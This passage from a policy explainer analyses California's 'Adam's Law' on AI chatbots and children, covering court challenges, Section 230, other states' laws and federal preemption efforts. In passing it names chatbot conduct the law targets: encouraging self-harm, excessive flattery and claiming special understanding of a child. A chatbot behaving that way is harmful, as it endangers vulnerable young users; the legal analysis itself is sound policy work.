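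NetChoice, the trade association that brought the Colorado case, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over similar warnings. In its announcement, NetChoice objects to "state-scripted" messages that discourage people from using a website (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reports a suit against AB 56, California's own social media warning law. Adam's Law should be easier for California to defend because operators word the referral themselves and the referral does not criticise the product.

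The alert to parents is more likely to survive a court challenge than the notice after serious self-harm, because an operator that objects to the alert can offer the helpline instead. The notice has no such alternative, but a court might agree with the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff that notices to parents are factual and impose a minimal burden.

How courts would treat **the limits on what a chatbot may say** is harder to predict. A rule against encouraging self-harm is easy to defend. The rules against excessive flattery and against claiming a special understanding of the child depend on the content and tone of a reply, and courts review content-based rules most strictly. An operator could also argue that "excessive praise" is too vague to follow.

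A challenger would probably do better to attack such provisions one at a time. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two social media cases back to lower courts because the challengers had attacked entire laws without examining their many applications. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) describes this as a rebuke to broad challenges. Adam's Law is also severable, so if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in force where they can work without it.

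### What would remain if the law fell?

If a court blocked the law's new chapter but left in place its deletion of SB 243's duties toward known minors, the gap expected in early 2027 would become permanent. Children would have less protection than they have today. California could argue that the deletion is not severable from the new chapter because the Legislature would never have removed the old duties without adding the new ones, and a court might restore the old duties. The self-harm protocol for all users would survive in either case.

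A court could also weaken Adam's Law without ruling on it. If a court blocked the Digital Age Assurance Act or SB 976, which the age rule relies on, operators might have no approved way to determine some users' ages and would then have to treat everyone as a child.

### Federal protection for online services

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network when a user posts something harmful.

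Section 230 immunity fits a chatbot badly because the company's own system writes the reply. An operator could argue that the reply draws on the user's prompts and other people's text, and this argument would be stronger if the chatbot only quoted a website. It would be weak against the crisis procedure, because a duty to show a helpline or notify a parent governs what the operator does after it finds a threat and does not make the operator liable for publishing someone else's words.

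Adam's Law also provides that nothing in it requires an operator to violate federal law. That clause avoids direct conflicts, but it would not prevent Congress from overriding the law.

### What other states do

Since 2025, legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care, and more than half of those states have enacted at least one, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (2026).

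New York's 2025 law on AI companions resembles SB 243. It requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts in users of any age and referring them to a crisis service, and as enacted it did not require operators to notify a parent. Colorado's 2026 law covers more products than California's because it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Based on draft regulations that Colorado released in August, Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age checks to satisfy both states.

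A state can act without a chatbot-specific law. In 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's developer under consumer protection, privacy and related laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Such a suit can punish past harm, but it does not establish in advance when an operator must refer a child or notify a parent.

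Which products the rules cover may vary more than the duties they impose. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to get state rules written to exempt some key products. A crisis referral rule that left out general assistants would not have covered the chatbot Adam Raine used.

### Could Washington override California?

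Companies that operate nationwide often prefer one federal rule to many state ones. Federal law can override, or "preempt," state law if Congress says so or if the two conflict. A warning from the president does not preempt state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump told them not to.

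The proposals in Congress differ in how much they threaten Adam's Law. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Adam's Law mostly regulates how companies offer finished chatbots to children, so California could argue that the draft would not preempt it. Operators might reply that the law's rules about memory and flattery affect how they build and train a model.

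Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that the White House was negotiating a broader bargain the same month: it would block state AI laws in exchange for federal measures that included the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification. Those measures would give children some federal protection, but a general online safety law would not necessarily require a chatbot company to offer a helpline or contact a parent. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Either plan's effect on Adam's Law would depend on whether the final wording spared state laws on child safety.

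The GUARD Act, a federal bill on chatbots and children, overlaps more directly with California's rules. Tech Policy Press notes that, like SB 243, it would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. An operator could comply with both disclosure requirements, so the federal one alone would not displace California's. If Congress wanted the GUARD Act to replace state rules, it would normally have to say so in the law.

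By mid-September, the chance of congressional action before the November elections was essentially gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), although a few senators were still trying. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will then have about six months to act before California's main duties begin.
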